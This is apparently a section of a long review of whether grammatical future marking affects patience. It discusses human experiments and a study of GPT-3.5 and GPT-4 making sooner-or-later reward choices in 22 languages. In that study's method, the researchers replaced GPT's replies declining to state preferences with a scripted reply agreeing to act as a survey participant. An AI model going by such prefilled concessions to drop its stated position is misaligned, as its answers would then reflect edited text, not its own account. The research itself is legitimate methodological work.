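A second experiment, with 598 bilinguals recruited through Facebook, used small tasks instead of money. Participants chose whether to begin with an enjoyable task, such as watching a funny clip, or a tedious one, such as counting cars in a video. Of those asked in a strong-FTR language, 67% began with the enjoyable task, compared with 60% of those asked in a weak-FTR language. With roughly 300 people in each group, this seven-point difference is a little under twice its standard error, which makes it borderline evidence. Everyone then made another choice in their other language, and comparing each person's two choices showed no significant effect. Ayres and colleagues suggest that having already done two tasks may have spoiled the comparison.

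Their last experiment tested the two mechanisms that Chen had proposed. They asked 570 bilinguals to mark the distance between "today" and "tomorrow", or between "now" and "later", on a slider without units. The distance mechanism predicts that people will mark a greater distance in strong-FTR languages. Participants marked a smaller one, averaging 0.55 of the slider's length against 0.59 in weak-FTR languages (p < 0.05), and Ayres and colleagues rejected the distance mechanism on this evidence. However, *Do Languages Generate Future-Oriented Economic Behavior?* (Ayres, Kricheli-Katz and Regev, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, had reported a greater distance in strong-FTR languages. Because the finding reversed between draft and publication, it is a poor basis for either conclusion and leaves the distance mechanism without clear support.

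Ayres and colleagues favour the precision mechanism instead, because the slider answers varied less in strong-FTR languages, with a standard deviation of 0.33 against 0.34 in weak-FTR languages. This gap is statistically significant but far too small to explain a 50-cent difference. Suppose the average slider distance represents the one-week wait, and $4 is the least someone would accept next week in place of $3 today. In Chen's formula, the change in spread then alters that minimum by less than one cent. The spread also reflects how much people disagree with one another, which is only indirectly related to how unsure each person is about a date.

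Even perfectly random assignment would not isolate the effect of future marking, because it assigns people a whole language. A question in German may bring to mind German banks or a thrifty grandmother, and so change how much someone trusts a promise of money next week. Ayres and colleagues recognise that a language may evoke cultural beliefs about time. They checked 56 features in an atlas of the world's languages and found none that divides their seven languages in the same way as future marking. This makes rival grammatical explanations somewhat less likely, but the atlas has no data on trust or wealth.

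### A control that creates an effect

The estimate of 50 cents may be wrong. Researchers usually add control variables to a regression to remove bias, but some variables introduce it. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2024) call a variable a "bad control" if adding it creates an unintended gap between a regression coefficient and the effect it should measure.

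Imagine an experiment with two kinds of English–German bilinguals, in equal numbers. Careful people do better on language tests and are also more patient.

| | Score in English | Score in German | Smallest later sum accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 8 | $3.50 |
| Careless | 8 | 7 | $4.50 |

Each person wants the same sum in either language, so language has no effect. If a coin toss decides each person's language, the average is $4.00 in both groups, and the experimenter correctly finds no effect.

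Now the experimenter controls for proficiency by comparing people who have the same score in the language of their questions. Among those with a score of 8, everyone asked in English is careless and wants $4.50, while everyone asked in German is careful and wants $3.50. English now appears to raise the price of waiting by a dollar. The coin toss had made the groups comparable, but controlling for proficiency made them differ in carefulness, because the toss determines which of each person's scores is used.

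In *The Common Problem of Bad Controls*, a comment accepted by a journal in November 2025, Clist (2025) argues that three recent papers on the savings hypothesis use control variables that increase bias. One reports an effect on individuals' patience, and the other two report effects on how companies smooth their income and how efficiently they invest. Because of restrictions on data sharing, Clist could publish a reanalysis of only one paper, almost certainly that of Ayres and colleagues, who are named in the comment's full title and whose data and code are public. After Clist fixed the problem, the effects were smaller and no longer statistically significant.

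The likely bad control is proficiency in the language of the questions, which all five main regressions for the money experiment include. Participants were more proficient in their strong-FTR languages, scoring 8.15 out of 9 on average when questioned in one of those and 7.45 when questioned in a weak-FTR language. Each extra point was associated with a demand about 44 cents lower. (The published table omits this coefficient's minus sign, but Ayres and colleagues write that more proficient participants were more patient.) Adjusting for the 0.70-point difference therefore adds about 31 cents to the estimated effect, which would be about 20 cents instead of 50 without the adjustment.

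The published distribution of answers gives much the same figure. If everyone who refused all the offers is treated as wanting $7, the average demand was about $4.23 in strong-FTR languages and $4.02 in weak-FTR ones. The difference of about 20 cents has a standard error of about 11 cents, so it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

Controlling for comprehension makes sense if people who read a question in their weaker language misunderstand it and take the money today. Participants asked in weak-FTR languages would then look less patient, and a simple comparison of the groups would hide part of any effect of grammar. But a test score also reflects what kind of person took the test, as in the example, and Ayres and colleagues themselves suggest that more fluent people may be more patient. Adjusting for the score therefore can't correct for comprehension alone. Ayres,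 Kricheli-Katz and Regev (2025) published a seven-page reply to Clist, *Languages and Future-oriented Economic Behavior*, in the same journal.

The corrected difference of 20 cents is still in the direction Chen predicted, so it doesn't show that the effect is zero. But the best-known experiment in favour of the hypothesis no longer provides strong evidence for it. Clist adds that the problem does not affect all research on the subject.

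### Choosing in a second language

Most bilinguals are more comfortable in one of their languages, and this can influence their decisions regardless of grammar. For instance, people who work through a problem in a foreign language are often less swayed by how it is framed. An experiment that switches people from their first language to their second therefore changes how comfortable they are in the language as well as its grammar.

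*How a second language and its future time reference impacts intertemporal decision* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested native speakers of Chinese, who chose between sooner and later rewards in either Chinese or English. Across three studies with 1,022 participants in total, those who used English were no less patient than those who used Chinese, but they scored lower on future orientation, a measure of how much people attend to and plan for the future.

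This result is hard to interpret because English was both the strong-FTR language and the foreign one. It appears to be evidence against an effect of grammar on choices, from more people than Ayres and colleagues had in their money experiment. But if using a foreign language made people more patient and future marking made them less so, the two effects could cancel out. The lower future orientation is just as hard to interpret, since either the foreign language or future marking could have caused it. Testing native English speakers in Chinese as well would help, because only an effect of grammar should reverse when the languages swap roles.

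Sprenger and Markowsky (2026), in *The Grammar of Economic Behaviour*, studied bilingual adolescents at schools in Germany who speak German and either Turkish or Russian. They class Turkish and Russian as strong-FTR. Instead of varying the language of the questions, they examined whether students with a better command of the strong-FTR language were less oriented to the future. They measured this by the students' willingness to invest time in learning, their mathematics grades and their own assessment of their patience.

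They found no sign of it. If anything, people who were more proficient in the strong-FTR language were slightly more willing to invest in learning. Ayres and colleagues had found a small association in the opposite direction. People who were relatively better at their strong-FTR language wanted more money for waiting, but the association was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for demographic characteristics and the languages involved.

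Neither pattern isolates the effect of grammar. A teenager who speaks Turkish well may have parents who put effort into teaching it and who also encourage schoolwork, which could hide a harmful effect of future marking. Grades and study time also depend on much besides patience. Even so, these students grew up with both kinds of grammar in one country's schools, so they are a good group in which to look for the long-term habit that Chen described. Sprenger and Markowsky suggest that the effects in earlier studies may come from culture passed down over generations, and not from grammatical structure alone.

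### What the human evidence supports

The gaps between language groups are probably real in some places. In Murten and in the Italian city, children from different language groups made different choices although they lived in the same town, and neither national laws nor the local economy can easily account for that. But it is still doubtful that grammar causes the gaps. The large effect in Chen's survey data weakened with more countries and years of data, and randomized experiments have produced either no effect on choices about money or one that depends on a questionable control. Most of these results are compatible with an effect of a few cents on a three-dollar choice, but not with one as large as the effect of unemployment, which Chen's survey estimates implied.

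German is also the weak-FTR language in much of the evidence that seems to favour the hypothesis. The patient children in both towns and the thriftier Swiss households spoke German, and the language appears in more of the pairs that Ayres and colleagues actually recruited than its share of the twelve would suggest. A tradition of thrift among German speakers would produce most of the same findings as an effect of future marking. Separating the two explanations would require testing in towns where the weak-FTR language is not German, and preferably is one whose speakers have no reputation for saving.

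If a language model gave more patient answers in German than in French, its answers would match the pattern in the choices of the students in Murten. But nobody has established that grammar explains the students' choices, so the match would not show that grammar explains the model's answers.

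## Tense or certainty: what future marking does to a choice

"You get $5 in a week" and "You will get $5 in a week" promise the same payment. English generally requires a future marker in predictions, but a promised payment is more like a scheduled event, so both sentences sound natural. Researchers can therefore make the same offer to people who share a language and a culture, changing only the verb. This avoids the main weakness of comparing German speakers with French speakers, who differ in culture as well as language.

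### Changing only the verb

Banerjee and Urminsky (2020), in *What You Are Getting and What You Will Be Getting*, ran nine studies of this kind in English, with 3,744 participants in total. They first asked which of two payments would come sooner, for example "Bob gets $20" or "John will get $20". Participants picked "gets" as the earlier payment 86% of the time, averaged over comparisons with four other verb forms, and "will get" only 42%. So English speakers infer something about timing from tense.

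Other participants chose between offers such as "You get $19" and "You will get $21", with no dates. They chose a present-tense offer 13 percentage points more often when the other offer was in the future tense. This advantage was 23 points when the amounts were equal and 8 points when they differed. It mostly disappeared when the amounts varied more widely or the offers included any information about timing.

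| Timing stated in the offers | Amounts | Advantage of present over future tense |
|---|---|---|
| None | $19 to $21 | 13 points (p < 0.001) |
| None | $10 to $30 | 3 points (p = 0.18) |
| "Soon" in both | $19 to $21 | −0.5 points (p = 0.82) |
| "Later" in both | $19 to $21 | −1.8 points (p = 0.47) |
| Exact delays or dates | $30 or $50 | 2 points (p = 0.16) |

The last row comes from the largest study, in which 1,460 people made choices such as $30 today or $50 in six weeks. Its standard error is small enough that an advantage of much more than five points is unlikely. The same people responded to other small changes in wording. Giving calendar dates instead of delays shifted their choices by 14 points, and stating the zero payment ("$30 today and $0 in six weeks") shifted them by 17. Inattention therefore can't explain why tense made no difference.

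Banerjee and Urminsky conclude that tense is a weak clue about timing, which people use only when they have no other. If the future tense worked by bringing distant events to mind, it should have done so whether or not the offer included a date. When both payments were due "soon", which doesn't indicate their order, people asked which came first still named the present-tense payment, but people choosing between the payments didn't use that inference. Psychologists have found something similar in experiments on learning, where an established predictor of an outcome stops people from paying attention to an additional one. Since everyday decisions nearly always come with some information about timing, Banerjee and Urminsky think it highly unlikely that tense affects saving in this way.

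Most of their questions put the two offers in different tenses, whereas the savings hypothesis concerns people who would mark both as future. One study compared pairs of offers both in the present tense with pairs both in the future tense and found no difference in patience (p = 0.89), though it had only 113 participants.

Josie Chen, Tai-Sen He and Yohanes Riyanto had tested a similar change in Chinese, and Angerer and colleagues later repeated their experiment in German. (Keith Chen, who proposed the savings hypothesis, is a different person.) Chinese speakers can add the future marker *jiāng* to a sentence or leave it out. In the experiment, 159 students in Singapore and 155 in Taiwan chose, for real money, between 100 tokens and a larger sum one to eight weeks later. Each student heard the later offers through earphones, either always with the marker, 72 times in all, or always without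 it.

Without the future marker, students required weekly interest of about 20% in Singapore and 11% in Taiwan to wait. With it, the required rate was 0.4 percentage points lower in Singapore and 1.3 points lower in Taiwan. Neither difference is statistically significant, and both are opposite to what Keith Chen predicted. Judging by the standard errors, the marker is unlikely to have raised the required rate by more than about two points in Singapore or one in Taiwan.

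Chinese speakers may ignore the marker because their grammar never requires it. To address this objection, Josie Chen's *Does future time reference framing increase temporal discounting?* tested nearly 600 people who spoke only English. Tense again had no effect that supported the hypothesis.

The one partly positive result with stated dates is from Germany. Ziemann (2022), in *You will receive your money next week!*, offered 174 people €7 in three weeks or up to €12 in six weeks. The later offer was always in the future tense, while the sooner one was in the present tense for about half the participants and in the future tense for the rest. Participants who saw the sooner offer in the present tense chose it 1.8 times out of ten on average, compared with 1.6 times for the others, a difference well within chance. Among men, those who saw the present tense chose the sooner offer significantly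 more often (p = 0.035), while women showed a non-significant difference in the other direction. But Ziemann had not predicted a difference between men and women, and testing the sexes separately gives more chances of a significant result, so the finding is weak evidence until it is replicated.

### A few verbs against a lifetime of speech

Like the Austrian experiment, these studies can't reproduce a lifelong habit of marking the future, and Josie Chen and her colleagues don't consider their result a refutation.

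Studies of people's own speech come closer to measuring the habit. Keller and colleagues tested four separate samples of Hungarian students and found no consistent link between their choice of tense and their patience.

One member of that team later tested whether a single sentence could make people more patient. In *A One-Sentence Nudge Against Present Focus* (Aliaev and Kiss, 2025), 210 students in Budapest made eight choices between 10,000 forints now and a larger sum in two weeks. About half also read a sentence asking them to think about the possibilities the money would offer. These students accepted the later payment at slightly lower sums, but the difference of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations was not statistically significant. The experiment didn't vary tense, and with 210 people it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. A null result from a sample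 this small doesn't rule out a modest effect, so the larger samples in English and Hungarian matter more.

### "Will", "may" and the chance of being paid

One of Banerjee and Urminsky's results was the opposite of what the temporal account predicts, which holds that future marking makes events seem more distant or more precisely placed in time. When one offer said "someday" and the other "eventually", and the amounts were similar, participants preferred the offer in the future tense by 5 points (p = 0.007). A follow-up test suggested that "will get" sounded more likely to happen than "get". The preference could be due to chance, given the number of tests, but it fits the modal account, the rival explanation that Robertson, Roberts and their colleagues have developed.

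According to the modal account, future marking mostly expresses how sure the speaker is. In their earlier ratings study, Robertson and Roberts found that English and Dutch speakers judged statements about the future to be highly certain in both the present and future tenses. Tense did not affect how far away the event seemed. People rated future tenses at about 70 to 80% certainty and weak modal verbs such as "may" at about 30 to 40%.

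Certainty matters because people discount rewards for risk as well as for delay. Suppose someone has a yearly discount rate δ of 0.10 and multiplies a reward's value by the chance of getting it. To them, 1,000 tokens that are certain to arrive in twelve months are worth 909 today. If they think the chance of payment is 95%, the tokens are worth 864. That doubt lowers the value as much as waiting about six and a half months longer would.

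When both rewards lie in the future, equal doubt about each cancels out, so the modal account can explain impatience only if doubt grows with delay. Robertson and Roberts have some evidence that it does, since English speakers used more low-certainty language than Dutch speakers as events became more distant. If the perceived chance of payment falls by 1% with each month of delay, someone with a δ of 10% will choose like someone with no doubts and a δ of 24%. A researcher who sees only choices between dated rewards can't tell this person's doubt from impatience.

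The account allows future marking to either increase or reduce patience. English speakers who use "will" for a prediction express high certainty, which should make them more patient, while those who use "may" or "might" express low certainty, which should make them less patient. The overall effect of English grammar on patience depends on how often speakers use each kind of verb and how strongly each affects them. This makes the account harder to refute than Keith Chen's, which predicts that future marking always reduces patience.

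### Do people who say "will" discount more?

Robertson and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other in *Language and economic behaviour*. Participants completed roughly 25 sentences about the future in which the verb was uninflected, such as "It {RAIN} tomorrow", and then made hypothetical choices between money now and £10 or €10 later. A program calculated the share of sentences in the future tense. It didn't count a sentence as future tense if it contained any other marker of certainty or doubt, as in "It will possibly rain".

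| | English, 2017 | Dutch, 2017 | English, 2020 | Dutch, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 113 | 122 | 301 | 305 |
| Sentences in the future tense | 59% | 33% | 59% | 20% |
| Sentences in the present tense | 6% | 40% | 7% | 55% |
| Correlation of future tense with log k | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Average log k | −3.15 | −3.17 | −2.97 | −3.77 |

Since a higher k means less patience, the negative correlations mean that English speakers who used the future tense more were more patient. The temporal account predicts the opposite. Both English correlations are statistically significant but weak, and neither Dutch correlation differs clearly from zero.

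Robertson and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. They multiplied the difference in future-tense use between the languages by the slope that links future-tense use to log k among English speakers. The result was −0.87 in the 2017 study (90% interval −1.50 to −0.28) and −0.50 in the larger one (−0.83 to −0.19). The extra future marking in English would therefore lower k by 58% in the 2017 study and 39% in the larger one.

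In 2017 the English and Dutch speakers' averages were almost the same, and in the larger study the typical k was about 2.2 times as high in English as in Dutch, so the figures above do not mean that English speakers were more patient. In the model, something other than the future tense accounts for that gap. It may have nothing to do with language, because the researchers recruited the Dutch participants through one company in late 2018 and the English participants through another in May 2020, early in the pandemic.

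The English correlation also has two possible explanations. English speakers hardly ever used the plain present, so those who used "will" less must mostly have used words like "may" and "probably" more. Saying "will" could make people more patient, or saying "may" could make them less patient, and we can't tell which from the share of future-tense sentences.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that the correlation is missing in Dutch because Dutch speakers have different alternatives to a future verb. English speakers choose between "will" and weaker verbs, which makes "will" sound certain. Dutch speakers can also use the bare present, as in *Morgen regent het*, which sounds like a statement of fact, so a future verb may sound less certain by comparison. If this is right, marking the future has different effects in different languages, and Keith Chen's code for 129 languages combines effects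 that should be kept separate.

### Low-certainty words and lower values

Robertson, Roberts and colleagues measured the use of low-certainty language directly in the four studies of *Low-certainty modals not future tenses cause increased psychological discounting in English* (2025, *Cognition* 267). One study compared how English and Dutch speakers valued rewards that differed in delay and probability. The odds of using low-certainty language were about five times as high for English speakers as for Dutch speakers. When people used it, they valued the reward 0.97 units lower, compared with an average value of about 19.6, after adjustment for the stated delay and probability. Using the future tense changed neither the value people gave the reward nor how distant it seemed.

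In the supplement, Robertson and colleagues also tested the precision mechanism, Keith Chen's idea that future marking gives people more exact beliefs about timing. They measured how much each person's distance ratings varied for the same delay. English speakers' ratings varied less, as the mechanism predicts. But people who used the future tense more gave more variable ratings, so future marking doesn't seem to explain why the English ratings were more consistent.

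Another study tested bilinguals in both English and Dutch, which held each person's upbringing constant. Participants used more low-certainty modal verbs in English, and when they used these verbs, they valued the reward 0.41 units lower (95% interval 0.07 to 0.75), against an average of 19.3. In a model that also included future tense, the estimated effect of English through these verbs was −0.72 (90% interval −1.06 to −0.39), although multiplying the coefficients in the supplement gives about −0.54. The estimated effect through the future tense was 0.08, with an interval that included zero.

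These estimates are not in units of value, because they multiply a change in log-odds by a change in value, so Robertson and colleagues avoid interpreting their size. A rough conversion suggests that the effects are very small. For a typical participant and reward in the first comparison, the coefficients imply about a 15% chance of low-certainty language in Dutch and 48% in English. Each use of such language lowers the value by 0.97 units, so that difference lowers the average value by about 0.3 units, or less than 2%. For the bilinguals, the same calculation gives about 0.03 units.

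Even if the bilinguals had never used a low-certainty verb in Dutch and had always used one in English, this would have lowered their valuations in English by only 0.41 units. English lowered them by an estimated 0.50 units more through other routes. If English was their second language, one of these could be that they were less comfortable in it. So low-certainty verbs may contribute to the difference between the languages, but they seem to explain only a small part of it.

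The modal account also predicts that English speakers will judge probabilities to be lower than Dutch speakers do, even when the task involves no reward or waiting. Robertson and colleagues tested this by asking people to estimate probabilities from pictures. With future tense included in the model, the estimated effect of English through low-certainty verbs was −0.03 (90% interval −0.07 to 0), and the overall difference between English and Dutch speakers was not statistically significant. *Increased low-certainty modal verb use in English relative to Dutch* (Lu, 2024), an undergraduate thesis by one of Robertson's co-authors, used a similar task with dots, and its mediation result fell short of significance. The temporal account gives no reason to expect a difference on this task, so a larger replication would be especially valuable.

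In the remaining study in *Cognition*, corporate executives from countries with weak-FTR languages used fewer low-certainty modal verbs and more present-tense statements about the future than matched Americans, but used the future tense equally often. This suggests that the contrast in expressions of doubt extends beyond English and Dutch. The study doesn't show that the way executives talk affects what they choose.

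### How far the modal account has been tested

Mediation analysis can't establish that low-certainty language causes low valuations. Testing bilinguals in both languages makes the comparison between languages fairer, but nobody assigned the participants to say "may" or "will". Someone who distrusts a promise of money may both say "may" and value the money less. Adjusting for the stated odds doesn't fix this, because people can doubt those odds. Robertson and colleagues also fitted a model in which low valuations lead to low-certainty language. They found weaker evidence for it, with a 91% probability that the effect had the predicted sign, but falling that slightly short of their 95% threshold is a weak basis for deciding the direction of cause.

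Changing only the verb in an offer works less well for testing certainty than for testing tense. "You may get £10 in a month" is a worse offer than "You will get £10 in a month", so anyone who understands English should value it less. To test the effect of speaking habits, researchers would have to change how people talk about unrelated events, for example by having them practise weather forecasts with "may" or with "will", and then give everyone identically worded choices about money.

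The accounts also make different predictions about guaranteed payments. A credible guarantee should shrink the gap between languages if speakers of one language are less patient because they doubt that the money will come, but not if the future merely feels further away to them. The gap in Murten was large despite a written guarantee, and the gap in the Italian city remained after controls for risk attitudes. Both results are some evidence against an explanation based on risk, but neither is decisive, because a guarantee may not remove a habit of doubt, and a person's attitude to risk is different from their belief about how large the risk is.

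Future costs could provide another test. Robertson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Germans were more likely to say they would pay to plant trees when the choice was in the future tense. This contradicts the temporal account, under which people should pay less for a more distant benefit. It would fit the modal account if the future tense made the consequences seem more certain. However, German speakers can also use the bare present for future events, so by the reasoning Robertson and colleagues apply to Dutch, the future tense should make the consequences seem less certain.

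English and Dutch are closely related, and both form the future partly with modal verbs, so they can't settle how far the account generalises. French and Spanish speakers can put the future in the verb's ending, as in *fera*, and don't have to choose from a set that includes "may" and "might". Finnish and Chinese have no future tense of the Dutch kind. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend close studies of a few languages at a time. French and Italian should be among them, because the clearest differences in patience between neighbours are between German speakers and speakers of those two languages. The modal account can explain those differences only if French and Italian speakers express more doubt about the future than German speakers do, and the studies of English and Dutch can't show whether they do.

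## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 asked in 22 languages

The first direct test of the savings hypothesis on language models dates from 2023, when the evidence from people looked stronger than it does now. Ayres and colleagues had just published their experiment with bilinguals, and Clist's criticism came more than two years later. Goli and Singh, two researchers at the University of Washington, mainly wanted to know whether companies could survey a language model instead of customers for market research. They used choices between sooner and later rewards because economists had already measured how people make them. They also compared languages because a model with the wrong overall level of patience might still reproduce the differences between groups of people, such as German and English speakers.

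Goli and Singh used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their results describe two early models, not language models in general. They found these models less patient than people, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues later found newer models more patient than people. Goli and Singh's *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (2024), published in *Marketing Science*, has the same main findings as the preprint.

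### Sixty-three offers in each language

In every question, the sooner reward was 1,000 tokens in one month. The later reward came 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12, 18, 24 or 36 months after that. Goli and Singh set the later reward so that waiting earned a yearly rate of 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 or 200%. For a rate i and a gap of g months, the later reward is 1,000 × (1 + i)^(g/12) tokens.

| Yearly rate offered | 1-month gap | 6-month gap | 12-month gap | 36-month gap |
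|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,004 | 1,024 | 1,050 | 1,157 |
| 25% | 1,018 | 1,118 | 1,250 | 1,953 |
| 100% | 1,059 | 1,414 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 200% | 1,095 | 1,732 | 3,000 | 27,000 |

Yearly rates make the rewards for short waits sound larger than they are. At 200% a year, waiting one extra month earns only 95 tokens. Goli and Singh offered no rate above 200% because the human studies they had consulted all put the discount rate below 100%, and they judged the range wide enough to estimate a discount rate for the models.

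GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the questions in the most widely spoken languages and in others added for their weak future-time reference (FTR), following Chen's classification. Ten of the 22 languages count as weak-FTR: Danish, Estonian, Finnish, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Mandarin, Norwegian and Swedish. The strong-FTR languages are Arabic, Bengali, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. GPT translated the prompts from English, so a difference in answers between two languages may come from the translation as well as the grammar.

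### Getting the models to take part

GPT has no memory of earlier questions when researchers use it through OpenAI's programming interface. They have to send the whole conversation with each new question, including the model's replies, so they can rewrite those replies.

Goli and Singh's opening message asked the model to assume that it was a survey participant paid in tokens, and to answer only "(1)" or "(2)". GPT sometimes responded that, as an AI language model, it had no preferences. To avoid such refusals, they replaced its response with one they had written, in which it agreed to take part and choose an option. This edited reply also commits the model more firmly to playing a participant. Each question followed the same opening in a fresh conversation, so no answer could influence a later one. Most human surveys lack this advantage, because people who answer a long list of such questions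 remember the earlier offers.

Language models also tend to favour whichever option comes first. Goli and Singh put the sooner reward first in half of the samples to keep position from favouring either reward. Any answers that depend on position still pull the overall share choosing the sooner reward towards 50%, because a model that always picked option (1) would choose each reward equally often.

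GPT-3.5 answered each question 100 times in each language. GPT-4 answered only 10 times, because it cost more and OpenAI limited the number of queries. Ten answers give an imprecise estimate for a single question. If the true chance of choosing the later reward is 16%, the observed share has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Combining all 63 questions gives 630 answers per language and reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points.

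A third study prompted GPT-4 to think step by step before choosing and to explain its decision. A follow-up query then asked GPT to state the option chosen in the explanation. Goli and Singh also analysed the reasons given. The three studies gave the following shares.

| Model and method | Answers | Share choosing larger-later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answer only | 138,600 | 22% |
| GPT-4, answer only | 13,860 | 16% |
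| GPT-4, chain of thought | 13,860 | 34.5% |

GPT-3.5's answers hardly depended on what it was offered, so these shares misleadingly make it look more patient than GPT-4 when both answer directly.

### Why GPT-3.5 has no discount rate

GPT-3.5 chose the later reward about as often when waiting earned 5% a year as when it earned 200%. Goli and Singh checked this with a regression that compared answers only within the same language and gap. Each extra 1,000 tokens in the later reward raised the chance of choosing it by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size. At the longest gap, raising the later reward from 1,157 tokens to 27,000 would increase that chance by about 3 percentage points.

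When the regression did not hold the length of the wait constant, larger rewards seemed to make GPT-3.5 slightly less likely to wait. This is because the largest rewards come with the longest waits, and the model did respond to the length of the wait.

No discount rate can describe answers like these, because they contain no switch from the sooner reward to the later one. Applying the choice rule anyway produces extremely large estimates. For example, if the share of sooner choices at a twelve-month gap falls only from 78% to 75% as the offered rate rises from 5% to 200%, fitting those shares requires a δ of about 3,000, or 300,000% a year, and a noise parameter μ of about 6. Both estimates grow without limit as the two shares get closer. Goli and Singh therefore considered the GPT-3.5 data unsuitable for estimating a discount rate.

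To test whether GPT-3.5 could compare the amounts, Goli and Singh offered both rewards on the same date, for example 1,000 or 1,041 tokens in two months. The larger reward went up to 7,376 tokens. GPT-3.5 chose it in 74% of 107,800 answers, and somewhat more often when the difference was greater. So it could compare amounts to some extent, but apparently did not use the comparison when the dates differed.

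Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, after the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Likewise, the amounts affected GPT-3.5's choices only if the dates were the same.

GPT-3.5's answers were less consistent than the label "lexicographic" suggests. A strictly lexicographic chooser that puts time first would always take the sooner reward, or the larger one when the dates matched. GPT-3.5 chose the sooner reward 78% of the time and, when the dates matched, the larger one 74% of the time. Goli and Singh therefore use a looser, probabilistic definition, which requires only that the amounts affect the choice probabilities when the dates match and not otherwise.

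Still, nobody has a reason to prefer 1,000 tokens to 7,376 paid on the same day. Even for that pair, the paper's regression implies that GPT-3.5 picked the larger sum only about 79% of the time. A model that picked by position in half of its answers and chose the larger sum in the rest would score 75%, so a strong position bias could account for most of the errors. Whatever the cause, answers from a model that often fails to pick the larger of two simultaneous payments are a poor measure of patience.

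### The language gap in GPT-3.5

The answers varied widely by language. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward least often in Russian (6.6% of the time) and most often in Malay (37.2%). This difference is in the direction the savings hypothesis would predict, since Russian is a strong-FTR language and Malay a weak-FTR one.

The average share of later-reward choices was 23.2% in weak-FTR languages and 20.4% in strong-FTR languages. Goli and Singh report this 2.8-point difference as highly significant, with a standard error of 0.7 points, but that standard error doesn't reflect the small number of languages compared. The odds of GPT-3.5 choosing the later reward were 0.85 times as high in strong-FTR languages as in weak-FTR ones. Chen's survey estimate for saving was 0.70, so the association is weaker in the model than the one he reported for people. The 2.8-point difference is also small next to the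 30.6-point gap between Russian and Malay, and most of the prompt language's effect on GPT-3.5's answers was unrelated to the two-way classification.

The 2.8-point difference between the two groups of languages is in how often GPT-3.5 picked the later option, regardless of what that option paid. It can't be a difference in discount rates, since GPT-3.5 didn't have one. Because the model's answers barely depended on the size of the reward, they can't provide much evidence about the savings hypothesis, even if the difference has the predicted sign.

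### GPT-4's discount rates

GPT-4 chose the later reward more often when that reward was larger, so a discount rate at least makes sense for its answers. Goli and Singh pooled the languages in each class and estimated an interval for δ. The last column below converts each interval into the number of tokens in thirteen months that would be worth as much as 1,000 tokens in one month.

| Method | Languages | Yearly discount rate δ | Equally good later sum |
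|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | weak-FTR | 1.715–1.948 | 2,715–2,948 |
| Answer only | strong-FTR | 1.948–2.210 | 2,948–3,210 |
| Chain of thought | weak-FTR | 1.206–1.367 | 2,206–2,367 |
| Chain of thought | strong-FTR | 1.301–1.470 | 2,301–2,470 |

When GPT-4 answered directly, the two intervals met at 1.948 but didn't overlap. Their midpoints put the typical discount rate at about 183% a year in weak-FTR languages and 208% in strong-FTR ones. Over a one-year gap, the later payment would have to be about 9% larger in a strong-FTR language for GPT-4 to choose it. Over a one-month gap, the sum equivalent to 1,000 tokens a month earlier is 1,091 tokens in weak-FTR languages and 1,098 in strong-FTR ones, a difference most people would hardly notice.

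Both rates are close to the highest Goli and Singh offered. In strong-FTR languages, GPT-4 was about equally likely to choose either reward when waiting earned 200%, and it usually chose the sooner one at every lower rate. The estimates for direct answers therefore depend heavily on the last row of the grid.

Asking GPT-4 for reasoning first lowered δ by 0.55 in weak-FTR languages and 0.69 in strong-FTR languages. It also reduced the difference between the two classes from about 0.25 to about 0.10, and the intervals now overlap, so the language gap is less certain. The change of method affected GPT-4's measured patience more than twice as much as the largest gap between the classes.

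The rise in the share of later choices, from 16% to 34.5%, probably overstates how much more patient the answers became. A perfectly consistent chooser with a δ of 1.3 would accept only the 200% offers, which make up one-seventh of the grid, or 14%. GPT-4 chose the later reward far more often than that, so its choices after reasoning must also have been fairly noisy, or quite different from one language to another. Noise can raise the share of later choices without any increase in patience. The drop in δ is better evidence that the reasoning made GPT-4's answers more patient, because the estimate separates the discount rate from the noise.

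### How the rates compare with people's

Human discount rates are usually much lower. In *Individual Discount Rates*, Matousek, Havranek and Irsova combined results from laboratory and field experiments and found an average of 33% a year after correcting for publication bias. Someone who consistently applied that rate would choose the later reward for every offer of 50% or more in Goli and Singh's grid, which is 57% of the questions. GPT-4 chose the later reward in 16% of them, and in 34.5% with reasoning.

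Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Discounting Behavior*, estimated a lower average discount rate, 9%, from choices that 413 Danish adults made in 2009. They argue that such estimates should allow for people valuing each extra krone less than the one before. Goli and Singh's formula doesn't, so some of the difference between 9% and GPT-4's rate may come from the method.

Goli and Singh worried that the word "token" might make the models behave oddly, so they repeated the study with Danish kroner in Danish and US dollars in English, the currencies used in the human experiments they wanted to compare with. They report these checks alongside the main results and conclude that GPT-4's discount rates are considerably higher than people's.

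The tests still differ greatly when the currency is matched. In the Danish experiment by Harrison and colleagues, participants saw the interest rate for each delayed payment. In an earlier laboratory study that they built on, telling people the rate had substantially lowered the discount rates they revealed. GPT-4 was given only the amounts and dates, and when it answered directly it could not write out a calculation. To identify 1,018 tokens after one extra month as a 25% yearly return, it would have had to calculate the compound interest without any intermediate steps. Some of the improvement with chain of thought might come from making this calculation possible, but the design doesn't test this.

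The length of the wait also matters, because people often look extremely impatient over short periods, as some of the students in Murten did. Harrison and colleagues used gaps of six months to three years, whereas four of Goli and Singh's nine gaps were shorter than six months. In the studies that Harrison and colleagues reviewed, typical yearly rates for waits of less than a year ranged from about 13% to billions of percent. So GPT-4 was impatient by the standard of careful experiments with waits of several months or more, but its rates are within the range that researchers have found in people.

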